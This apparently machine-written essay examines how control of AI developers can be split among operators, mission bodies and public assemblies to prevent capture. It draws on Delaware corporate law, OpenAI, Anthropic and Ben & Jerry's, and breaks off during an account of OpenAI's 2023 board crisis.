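# Splitting control of an AI developer among an operator, a mission body and public bodies

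## What it means to capture an AI developer

In most AI developers, the companies that build, sell and run artificial intelligence systems, investors choose the people in charge. Two leading American developers are exceptions. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and a trust elects a majority of the directors of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each has an operator, the for-profit company that runs the business, and a mission body, a foundation or trust with legal power over the operator and a duty to a stated purpose. Some proposals add an assembly of citizens and a shared body to hold the technology. These designs are all meant to keep any single group from using the company for its own ends.

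Capture means that one group gains lasting control of decisions meant to serve a wider purpose. An investor has captured a company if it can win every future argument with the board, but winning a single argument is not enough. External capture is by outsiders, such as an investor, a buyer or a government. Internal capture is by insiders, such as founders, executives, or directors who serve on both a body and the one meant to check it. A defence against one kind of capture can make the other more likely. For example, shares that give founders extra votes block a hostile buyer but also make the founders hard to remove.

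### How control of an ordinary company works

McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) point out in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that a majority of large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so most of the relevant law is Delaware's. Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*, shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting, and each share carries one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise. The candidates with the most votes win, so the owner of just over half the shares can normally fill every board seat.

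The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* puts the board, not the shareholders, in charge of running the business. The board also ordinarily appoints the chief executive, so shareholders who dislike what the chief executive is doing must work through the directors. A majority of the shares can usually remove directors with or without cause.

Share classes can give a minority owner control of the board. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* allows a company to issue stock with full votes, limited votes or none. The company's charter may also reserve certain board seats for one class to fill, and only that class can then remove those directors without cause. Suppose founders own 10 per cent of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else owns 90 per cent in shares with one vote each. The founders have 100 of every 190 votes, or about 53 per cent. A mission body can similarly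 hold shares that are worth almost nothing but elect most of the board.

A few holders tend to have most of the power in a startup from the beginning. Venture capital firms that back startups usually ask for board seats and for preferred shares, which pay out ahead of common stock and often carry vetoes over major decisions. Fan and Nguyen (2025) write in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that, as a result, a group of investors often holds most of the votes and can use the board to influence who runs the company and whether to sell it.

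### Routes to capture

Investors can steer a company without buying a majority of it. In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank committed up to $40 billion to OpenAI in two instalments. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, the second instalment would be as much as $30 billion if OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary changed how it shared out its returns by the end of 2025, with some room for delay, and $10 billion if it did not. Fortune (2025) reported that SoftBank would invest a total of $30 billion or $20 billion, excluding co-investors' money, and described the difference as an incentive for OpenAI to restructure quickly. OpenAI restructured in October 2025. SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) put the group's stake at about 11 per cent after the final payment in December.

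An 11 per cent stake is not enough to elect a board, and SoftBank did not invent the plan, since McDonnell and Rozenshtein were already discussing reports of a restructuring in October 2024. The condition made the plan harder to change. Such pressure on a single decision becomes capture only if the decision hands over control permanently.

A buyer can try to acquire the whole company at once. If the board of an ordinary listed company rejects a bid, the bidder can offer to buy stock directly from the shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so a rejected bidder does not have that option. In 2025, a group led by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now owns a rival, offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. *'OpenAI is not for sale'* (Ghaffary and Metz, 2025) reports that the board unanimously refused.

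A government can capture an AI developer without owning any of it, through licensing, regulation and purchasing. McDonnell and Rozenshtein warn that governments could become the most dangerous actors if they enter an arms race, since a state that wants the power of AI has little reason to restrain it. They discuss reforms including a federal charter that a regulator could revoke and a preference for well-governed firms in public contracts. Both would let officials reward safety, but a later administration could use them to pursue other priorities.

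Inside the company, founder votes are the most obvious route to capture, and overlapping directors are a less visible one. A dual-board director sits on the boards of both the mission body and the operator, and so may have to review for the mission body a decision he or she approved at the operator. The Delaware Code does not forbid this. It protects directors from liability over a deal between two organisations that share them if disinterested directors who know the facts approve it, if disinterested shareholders approve it, or if the deal is fair. Where the other party is a controlling shareholder, as a mission body may be, board approval must come from a committee with power to reject the deal. These tests suit transactions but are of little use if the mission body never questions the operator because the directors who would have to ask also sit on the operator's board.

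Some groups fit neither category. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, coins the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who hold large equity stakes in a company that cannot work without them. Skilled researchers can leave together, and a cloud provider can withhold computing power. Because neither needs a vote to make a board give way, rules about shares and board seats may not cover them at all.

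### What a nonprofit parent, a PBC and a purpose trust each change

When a nonprofit controls the operator, the nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its charitable purposes, may not pay out profits to private owners, and typically choose their own successors. They can legally put the mission ahead of the operator's earnings. But according to *Amoral Drift*, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of these duties. If no director objects to a breach, enforcement usually depends on the attorney general alone.

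Making the operator a public benefit corporation, or PBC, changes the duties of its own board. A PBC is a for-profit company with shareholders, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. The statute does not rank them, and the law firm Morris Nichols confirms in a 2020 practice note that the public benefit has no priority over the others. A board that weighs safety against revenue and chooses revenue therefore appears to have complied with the statute.

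The directors also have strong protection. The code treats them as having met their duties if a balancing decision was informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". They owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so a person whom the company harms cannot sue to enforce the balance. Only shareholders can, and only if together they own at least 2 per cent of the stock. In a listed company, stock worth $2 million is enough if that is less. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the threshold is $10 billion. Listing the company would lower it to $2 million, which a small fund with strong views about safety could meet, though the fund would still have to overcome the directors' protection.

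A Delaware judge first tested that protection in a sale of control in July 2026. The case involved MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and has no connection with AI. According to shareholders who later sued, the company needed cash within days to satisfy its loan terms. Two funds that already held about a quarter of its stock and nearly $109 million of its debt offered $20 million. The terms let them convert the debt into stock at $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round. The deal would raise their stake to nearly 85 per cent. Owners of more than half the stock asked for a vote, but a committee of three disinterested directors approved the deal without one.

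In an ordinary company, the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, requires directors who sell control to seek the best price for shareholders. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P*, Vice Chancellor Cook (2026) held that PBC directors have no such obligation, because it would contradict their duty to balance. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) likewise treats this as a change in the purpose of directors' duties when control is for sale. Cook left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely than everyday decisions, and the suit failed under either standard. The plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested and complained that it had not searched hard enough for a better offer, which concerns only one of the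 three interests directors must balance.

The ruling helps a board that wants to turn down the highest bidder for the sake of its mission, but it equally helps one that hands the company to its lenders. The plaintiffs sued over dilution, while the students whom MPower exists to serve had no standing to bring any claim.

Dorff and Whitmer (2025) point out in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* that Delaware law lets the board of a public benefit corporation choose profit over purpose, even if a nonprofit appointed the directors. They propose that the operator's charter require the mission to take priority. Both had signed an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring plan, so they write as parties to the dispute, but their legal point does not depend on that.

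A purpose trust holds property, which can include voting shares, for a declared purpose and does not run a business. Because it has no named beneficiary, the law has to settle who can complain if the trustees neglect their task. Under the Delaware statute, as published by Counsel Stack, the trust document names an "enforcer", or the Court of Chancery appoints one if it does not. The document may give the enforcer, or someone else, the exclusive right to sue, in which case enforcement depends on whom the drafters chose. Anthropic's lawyers have described a trust that the company and long-standing groups of its shareholders can enforce. *Amoral Drift* doubts that the company or these shareholders would ever sue trustees for tolerating an unsafe but profitable strategy.

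### Appointment, consent, information and override

Legal form determines what duties directors owe and to whom, but a mission body's power depends on its specific rights, which come in four kinds.

An appointment right is the power to choose and remove directors. It gives its holder influence over everything the board decides, but only through the directors' judgement, and usually after a decision has been made. For example, the mission body can use this right to dismiss a director who approved a reckless product launch, but the right alone doesn't let it stop the launch.

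A consent right is a veto over a specified decision. It takes effect immediately, and its holder doesn't need to persuade the board. But it covers only the decisions its drafters thought to list, and the holder can block a plan without being able to replace it. MPower's lenders could appoint seven directors between them and also held consent rights. The company needed their written consent to issue stock, borrow, merge, change its corporate documents, alter the size of the board, hire or fire managers, or file for bankruptcy. OpenAI's 2025 examples of decisions that would need its nonprofit's consent were changes to the mission and a sale or other change of control. Dorff and Whitmer thought such vetoes were necessary but far from enough to preserve the nonprofit's existing control over how OpenAI develops and releases its technology.

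Both rights are of little use to a body that learns of decisions too late. An information right entitles its holder to see records or receive reports. A PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. Shareholders can also demand a company's books. The MPower plaintiffs never did, and Cook held that against them when they pleaded that they lacked the record to show that no balancing had taken place.

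An override is a rule that lets other parties set aside or abolish a body's powers. A trust that elects every director is still weak if shareholders can vote to dissolve it. Overrides have a proper use, because trustees can go astray as well as managers, but it is hard to decide who should hold them. Delaware's default rule for purpose trusts is fairly protective because it lets any serving enforcer block an attempt to modify the trust by agreement. However, the trust document can replace that rule, so the protection depends on the document's terms.

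### The arguments for and against dividing control

People who favour divided control base their case first on the scale of the possible harm. McDonnell and Rozenshtein list dangers ranging from bad health advice to weapons of mass destruction and autonomous systems that turn on humanity, nearly all of which would fall on people outside the company. Outside control is uncertain because regulators may know less than the firms they oversee and research can move abroad. Supporters of divided control therefore reason that some restraint has to come from within the company, and that shareholders' demand for returns works against it.

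*Amoral Drift* sets out an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how that demand operates. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a good price and plans to raise profits by polluting. A small shareholder who dislikes pollution knows that their own holding will not decide the outcome, so they sell. Directors foresee this and adopt the polluting strategy themselves before a bidder can, so the company pollutes even if no one involved is wicked. Hart and Zingales therefore look for ways to take power away from dispersed shareholders, such as unequal voting shares or a board modelled on a charitable foundation's.

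Dorff and Whitmer are more concerned with concentrated power. They ask who should benefit if a company builds artificial general intelligence, loosely a system that matches people across most kinds of work. Under OpenAI's own mission, everyone should. They do not trust the company's managers to keep that promise unsupervised, and want an independent enforcer with the resources to hold them to it.

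One objection to a pure nonprofit is that it cannot sell equity, so McDonnell and Rozenshtein expect it to struggle to raise capital and perhaps to attract researchers. Another is that it may be too cautious, which could delay cures for diseases or higher living standards. Hybrids can raise capital more easily. In late 2024, investors oversubscribed a $6.5 billion round in OpenAI while a nonprofit still controlled it. SoftBank's terms a few months later show that large investors may want changes in exchange, although SoftBank asked for changes to how returns were divided, not to how directors were chosen.

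Responsibility is harder to ensure, because a board that picks its own successors and answers to no shareholders may serve the mission faithfully for decades, or may drift through self-dealing or incompetence with nobody able to stop it. Fan and Nguyen think the structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are full of conflicts, and ask whether firms that write grand public purposes into their documents neglect ordinary good governance. They want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup.

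Others think the whole effort is misplaced. *Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened shareholders but did not check employees and suppliers, who are the more dangerous group, and that citizens who take the risks seriously should not leave them to private arrangements. Restraint at one company also does not bind its competitors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, who are more sympathetic, accept that point and suggest that the greatest risk of these structures may be that they lull regulators into doing less.

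They prefer to combine the two approaches. Regulators would regulate companies with stronger governance more lightly, and might appoint one or a few directors, but never a majority. Governments could also set up an independent organisation to hold patents, copyrights and trade secrets, and make them available only to companies that have proper governance and commit to safeguards.

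## A four-body design and the powers each body would hold

The fullest version of divided control has four bodies: an operator, a mission body, a shared technology body that holds the models and code and licenses them out, and a public assembly of citizens. If an independent organisation held the AI company's patents and trade secrets, the operator would no longer have sole control of the technology. No AI developer appears to have published a charter with all four bodies. The parts come from separate proposals, mainly the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, an essay by Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein on how AI companies could share control with workers and the public.

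### The argument of *Shared Code*

The essay, addressed to companies that train the most advanced models, argues that the usual form of technology startup tends to drift towards profit, whatever its founders promised. Such a startup takes money from venture capitalists and repays them by listing on the stock market or selling itself to a larger company. One of the essay's examples is Etsy, an online marketplace that abandoned its plans to become a PBC under pressure from investors.

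The four-body design would give workers a formal say in decisions, not just shares that pay out if the company succeeds. When the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks listed in 2021, it gave employees stock with ten times the votes of common stock. The public would take part through councils, which might hold a seat on the company's board. A trust or another outside organisation would protect the company's purpose. Different owners, including cooperatives, would hold different parts of the technology so that no single company controlled all of it.

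The Collective Intelligence Project warns that employees may lack the information to decide well, and that a few of them stand to become very rich, so nobody can count on employees to act in the public interest. It adds that experts disagree about whether speed or caution serves the public better, and that even an agreed answer would be hard to turn into rules. The Project offers its ideas as starting points for experiments and does not say which body should hold which power, so a charter would have to settle that.

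### The four bodies

The operator would be a public benefit corporation that trains models, sells products and employs the staff. The mission body would elect a majority of its directors, while investors and workers would elect the rest.

The mission body could be a perpetual purpose trust, which has no end date. In an essay, the Collective Intelligence Project considers this a stronger way to protect a company's mission than a nonprofit corporation, citing the clothing company Patagonia as an example. But a company owned by such a trust usually needs positive cash flow before it can raise money, and AI developers generally lacked that when the essay appeared. Anthropic's trust relies on a special class of shares instead of owning the company, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

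A lighter option is a golden share, a form of stock that carries a right to veto specified decisions and usually little or no claim on profits. The Collective Intelligence Project suggests that an outside organisation could hold one and use it as an "emergency brake" against particular violations of the mission. Investors might accept a golden share more readily than a trust because it leaves ordinary decisions alone. For the same reason, it does little to stop a company from drifting away from its mission through a series of decisions that aren't violations individually.

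In American policy debates, "golden share" can also mean a partial stake held by the government. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes such stakes in AI companies. In *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, it argues that government ownership of technology companies has reliably led to stagnation, cronyism and competitive decline. This argument is about states as owners, so it has little bearing on a foundation with a veto. But it is a reason not to give the golden share to a government agency, which could use it to capture the company.

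The closest published design for the shared technology body is hypothetical. *How should AI knowledge be governed?* (2026) describes a nonprofit foundation that holds a science-teaching model as a public trust. An academic committee maintains the core content, and a community council represents users and the people who maintain local versions. The foundation's charter forbids it to commercialise or transfer the model. The shared technology body could not supply an operator under that rule, so it would instead grant the operator a long licence with conditions.

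The shared technology body's members might include universities, other AI companies and the operator, with no group holding a majority. The PyTorch Foundation, which hosts a popular set of AI programming tools, has representatives of member companies on its governing board but keeps technical decisions separate, according to *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Warwick Business School's *OpenAI* suggests that AI companies could use the company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that has members but no shareholders and is used by the health insurer Bupa. If the shared body took this form, a bidder would have no shares to buy.

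The public assembly would consist of citizens chosen by lottery, who would hear from experts before deciding. One Project's *How to Make AI* proposes that such assemblies set the rules on what AI can and cannot do. Within a single company, the assembly could have the narrower job of making rules in advance for sensitive uses, such as policing and war, and voting on any sale of the company or change to its charter. It would not vote on individual products.

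### Who proposes, who consents and who can override

None of these proposals gives a full list of powers. One way to allocate six of the most important is as follows.

| Power | Who proposes | Who must consent | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Chief executive | Operator's board | Mission body, but only to restore guaranteed funds for safety work and for the other bodies |
| Chief executive | Operator's board | Operator's board, after consulting the mission body | Mission body, by replacing directors |
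| Model release | Operator | Mission body, on safety grounds alone | Nobody can force a release; the mission body can later order a withdrawal |
| Licensing of the technology | Shared technology body or an applicant | Shared technology body; also the mission body for sensitive uses or publication of a model | Public assembly, through rules made in advance for sensitive uses |
| Sale of the company | Operator's board | All four bodies, and shareholders where the law requires it | Nobody |
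| Charter change | Any of the four bodies | All four bodies, and shareholders where the law requires it | Nobody |

The arrangements for the budget and the chief executive resemble those at the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's, which *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes in detail. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to share control with an independent board. Unilever appointed the chief executive, who was responsible for finance, operations and anything the contract did not give to someone else. The board looked after the social mission and the brand, and it could block any licensing of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Nine of its eleven seats belonged to directors who chose their own successors.

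That board could not dismiss the chief executive. In the four-body design, the mission body can remove the chief executive indirectly, by replacing the operator's directors. It has no say in everyday spending beyond the guaranteed funds, because the operator has to be able to run the company without asking three other organisations for permission.

The rule for releases comes from OpenAI's restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The agreements oblige OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions, a priority that ordinary PBC law does not set. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, considers this the most important concession in the agreements.

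Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, needs a second body's consent because nobody can reverse it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that users can then remove the model's safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a fix. If customers instead use the model through the developer's own service, the developer can still add restrictions or cut off access.

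### A risky but profitable release

Suppose the operator finishes a model that would earn a lot of money but that helps users break into computer networks in tests. The operator proposes a release, and the mission body's experts find the safeguards too weak. They can refuse the release, and the operator's board cannot overrule them. The operator can return with stronger safeguards or propose starting with a small group of vetted customers. The shared technology body and the assembly have no vote because the weights would stay private.

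The refusal might not hold, even if the people who make it care only about the public. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, gives an example with numbers. A startup's controllers want to do as much good for society as they can. A safety feature would add 10 to their product's net value to society, but the investor they depend on will stop funding the company unless they release the product immediately. If the company closes, the value is zero. The outcome depends on what the product is worth without the feature:

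- At −15, the product would still be harmful with the feature, at −5. The controllers refuse to release it either way, and the investor's threat makes no difference.
- At −5, they refuse and the company closes. Without the threat, they would have added the feature and released a product worth 5, so society loses 5.
- At 5, they give in, because a product worth 5 is better than nothing. Society loses the 10 that the feature would have added.

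Weiss concludes that anyone assessing control of an AI startup should ask who is most indispensable to its survival. A formal veto does not stop investors, cloud companies or founders from threatening to withdraw what the company needs.

A shared technology body could reduce what the controllers lose by refusing. If the operator closed, the body would still hold the model and could license it to another company. If that company added the safety feature and, after some delay, released a product worth 8, the controllers in the last of the three cases would do better to refuse than to accept 5. But the second company would need its own money, computers and skilled staff, and if it had the same investor, it might face the same threat.

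### A takeover bid

Suppose a rival offers twice the market price for the operator. The operator's board can decline, since the directors of a PBC need not accept the highest bid. If the board wants to sell, all three of the other bodies must also agree.

The rival might then try to buy shares directly from investors. It would gain their claim on profits and their board seats, but the mission body would still elect most of the board. The shared technology body could also include a term in the licence allowing it to end the licence if control of the operator changed hands, which would leave the buyer with a brand and a sales force but no models.

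The charter would need to define a sale broadly, because others can take control without buying the company. Lenders can convert debt into a majority of the stock, as MPower's lenders did. A rival can hire most of the staff, or sign an exclusive licence that leaves the company independent in name only.

An owner can also leave a mission body in place and change who sits on it. In 2025, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, which then amended Ben & Jerry's bylaws. According to Fried and Reiter, a retroactive nine-year term limit removed the chair of the independent board and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. The former directors are challenging the changes in court. Any rule on charter changes would also have to cover bylaws, terms of office and codes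 of conduct.

### A government demand for access

Suppose a defence ministry asks for a version of the model to help identify bombing targets. The operator's chief executive could not grant the request, and a refusal would not be final. The request would go to the shared technology body as a licence application and, because the use is sensitive, to the mission body as well. If the assembly had already ruled out this use, neither body could approve it.

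*Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, argues that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO", and that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide. It makes this argument even though it credits Anthropic with resisting a government more forcefully than any other major AI company has.

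An assembly within a company would only partly meet this objection. It could claim to represent the public better than a chief executive does, but an elected government could claim a stronger mandate than a group of citizens drawn by lot. The charter could also govern how the company answers a request or a contract offer from the state, but it would have no force against a valid legal order.

*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that Anthropic's model kept processing targets after a government-wide ban because it was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. Consent would therefore have to come before installation, and the licence would have to preserve a practical way to withdraw the model. Another reason to make the rules in advance is that citizens without security clearance could not review the details of a particular request.

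### The arithmetic of capture and deadlock

Dividing power among the bodies can reduce the risk of capture, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of the four bodies has an independent 0.2 chance of being captured. If a decision needs the consent of all four, the chance that all four are captured is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.0016. If two of the bodies share directors and effectively count as one, the chance rises to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008, five times as high.

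Joint consent also makes it more likely that a good proposal will be blocked by mistake. If each body independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a sound proposal, the chance that at least one of the four blocks it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

| Rule | Chance that enough bodies are under capture to force a decision through | Chance that a sound decision fails |
|---|---|---|
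| Any one body can act alone | 59% | 0.01% |
| Three of the four must agree | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| All four must agree | 0.16% | 34% |
| All four must agree, but two count as one | 0.8% | 27% |

Splitting control therefore protects only the powers that need joint consent. If each of the four bodies could license the technology alone, the chance that at least one was captured would be 59 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a single body. In the table of powers, only a sale or a charter change needs all four consents. A release needs two, so its capture risk is 4 per cent, 25 times the risk for a sale.

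These figures depend heavily on the four bodies being independent. If they all relied on the same source of money, for example, there might also be a 5 per cent chance that one event captures all four. The risk under the strictest rule would then rise from 0.16 per cent to about 5.2 per cent. The design also weakens independence, because the mission body elects most of the operator's directors. Anyone who captured the mission body could eventually capture the operator, even if no one sat on both boards.

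Joint consent also guards only against new actions. If a company is already doing harm, requiring four bodies to agree before it stops would let the harm continue until they did. The mission body can therefore order a model's withdrawal without the others' consent.

### Deadlock, dependence and disputed boundaries

Under the strictest rule, the 59 per cent figure is also the chance that at least one captured body holds a veto, which it could use to demand favours in return for its consent. Fried and Reiter accuse the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's of extracting money for favoured recipients by using their power to hold up the company. Requiring three consents out of four would make this harder, since no single body could block a decision. With the same invented numbers, it would also cut the failure rate for sound decisions from 34 to about 5 per cent, but the risk of capture would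 be 17 times as high.

Investors could instead have an override. At Anthropic, a large enough majority of stockholders can abolish the trust. Fried and Reiter expect any future company that appoints guardians of its mission to want something similar, because guardians who answer to nobody can harm both investors and the mission. They base this on Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI, the only two companies they found where investors had no such power. That is a small sample, and Ben & Jerry's went about twenty years without an open conflict. Weiss warns that unusual structures may put off investors and skilled staff. An override might still reassure them, but it would also let investors bypass the other three bodies.

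Delay is a particular problem for the assembly. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours a worldwide process of in-person deliberation leading to a global citizens' assembly, but concedes there may not be time for one. Rules made in advance can speed up answers to foreseeable questions, but they help less when a new model can do something nobody on the assembly had considered.

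The other bodies would also depend on the operator for money. Fried and Reiter cite a 2025 Reuters report that Unilever threatened to stop the payments of about $5 million a year that Ben & Jerry's was making to the charitable foundation connected with its independent board. The guaranteed funds in the budget are meant to prevent this, but they would be worth little if the operator ran out of cash, so an endowment paid in at the start would be safer.

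It is harder to guarantee that the mission body is well informed. Weiss distinguishes between people who release something harmful for profit and people who misjudge the danger. Independent trustees reduce the first risk but may increase the second, because founders who have worked on a system for months or years know more about it than any outside director. The gap is widest before there is a product to examine. A mission body would need its own technical staff with access to the models, because relying on the operator's reports would leave it dependent on the people it was meant to check.

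Control over staff also matters because a body without it may be unable to control how its decisions are announced. This happened at Ben & Jerry's in July 2021, after the independent board decided to end sales in Israeli-controlled territories beyond the country's 1967 borders. The board wanted the announcement to leave out any mention of continued sales in Israel. But the chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, had the company's website add that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had to give its own version to a television network.

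The same dispute shows how hard it is to separate one body's remit from another's. The contract gave operations to one side and the brand to the other, but the decision not to renew a licence was at once a commercial matter, a question about the brand and a political act. The board claimed authority under the social mission. Fried and Reiter disagree, because that mission had concerned matters such as sustainability and philanthropy, and the company's charter called it nonpartisan. Their reading is not detached, since Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

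In an AI company, the same problem would arise over small changes to a model. A new version might count as a routine update, which the operator can make alone, or as a release that needs the mission body's consent. The charter could base the distinction on measurable results, such as the model's score on a test of hacking skills, but someone would have to choose the test and revise it as models improved.

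Someone must also decide what happens while the bodies are arguing. At Ben & Jerry's, the board went to court in July 2022 to stop Unilever from handing the Israeli business to the licensee, but the licensee ended up with permanent rights to sell the ice cream there. The two sides were still in litigation in 2026. A four-body charter could send disputes to a standing arbitrator with a deadline of a few weeks, and forbid any irreversible step, such as a sale or the publication of weights, until the arbitrator had ruled. The operator should not choose the arbitrator alone, because a body with that power might win every dispute about the limits of its own powers.

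## The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. It clearly had the legal power to do so, since no shareholder could outvote the directors and they needed nobody's consent. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had removed him gave up their seats. The case tests whether a mission body can use its legal powers effectively when staff and investors oppose it.

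### A nonprofit board over a capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and researchers, so it created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which could pay investors and employees returns only up to a limit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019).

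The caps were too high to restrain investors much. In July 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies", according to court filings examined by the technology news site GeekWire. *Non-profit motives* reports that OpenAI later changed the rule so that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate it would double about every four years.

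The board's legal control was much stronger. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain quotes, put the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". Investors and employees signed agreements accepting this, even if they lost their stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial interest in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board was also to decide when OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence, and Microsoft's licence did not cover technology beyond that point.

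Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and held 49 per cent of the for-profit arm, according to *Sam Altman Officially Returns to OpenAI as CEO With New Board* (Crouse, 2023). It had no board seat, but it had a consent right under the 2019 agreement. Changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners, mergers and dissolution needed approval from a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent, so it could block any of these, but it had no say over who ran the company.

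In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The three outsiders needed one insider's vote for a majority to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever voted with them.

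The directors lacked information about the company. McCauley and Toner testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman replied that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, though he conceded that he had probably not emailed the directors about that release. To investigate Altman, the directors relied on one of his subordinates, Sutskever, who later testified in Musk v. Altman, Elon Musk's unsuccessful suit over OpenAI's shift toward profit. The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’* reports his testimony that he had spent about a year gathering evidence at the board's request. The resulting document was reportedly 52 pages long, and he told the court that it concerned a "consistent pattern of lying".

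### From dismissal to return

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, the directors told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would become interim chief executive. At noon Pacific time on Friday, they told Altman and announced the decision in a statement (OpenAI, 2023), which said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as president. In making these changes, the directors used legal powers, namely the appointment rights that come with full control.

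Staff loyalty began to work against the board the same day, when Brockman, head of research Jakub Pachocki and several other researchers resigned. Microsoft, which had heard the news from Murati 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did, at first publicly accepted the change, saying in a statement that it "remains committed to Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023).

By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., which could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that it would cost roughly $25 billion to absorb OpenAI's team and match employees' pay and the shares they had not yet earned. Microsoft couldn't reverse the board's vote, but it had the financial power to hire away OpenAI's staff.

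On Sunday the board used its legal power again, replacing Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, because she had been trying to bring Altman and Brockman back. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team. He later testified that he would have preferred a different outcome, but that it would have been worse for them to join a competitor.

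The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" about the idea. The board could have proposed the merger on its own authority, but a merger was one of the few decisions Microsoft could formally veto.

On Monday hundreds of employees signed an open letter asking the board to rehire Altman and Brockman, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). They threatened to resign and join Microsoft. Murati signed first and Sutskever also signed, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Employees were loyal to Altman, but their threat was credible because they could move to Microsoft without giving up their pay. Shear also threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing,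 according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

By Tuesday the two sides were negotiating over a new board. Altman, who was then neither a director nor chief executive, texted Microsoft's leaders about possible members. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports that Nadella objected to two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. Altman proposed keeping D'Angelo and adding Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Summers got a seat even though Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought him "too risky".

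Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. That was legally true, since Microsoft could not appoint anyone, but the directors were choosing their successors while most of the company threatened to leave. *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports that the directors agreed that night to reinstate Altman and that Sutskever voted for his return. The board therefore used its legal authority for this last step too, though staff loyalty and Microsoft's money had forced it to act.

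Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The new board gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat, which improved Microsoft's access to information but gave it no control. In a message that OpenAI published on 29 November, Altman told the staff that the company had not lost any employees.

### The amoral drift argument

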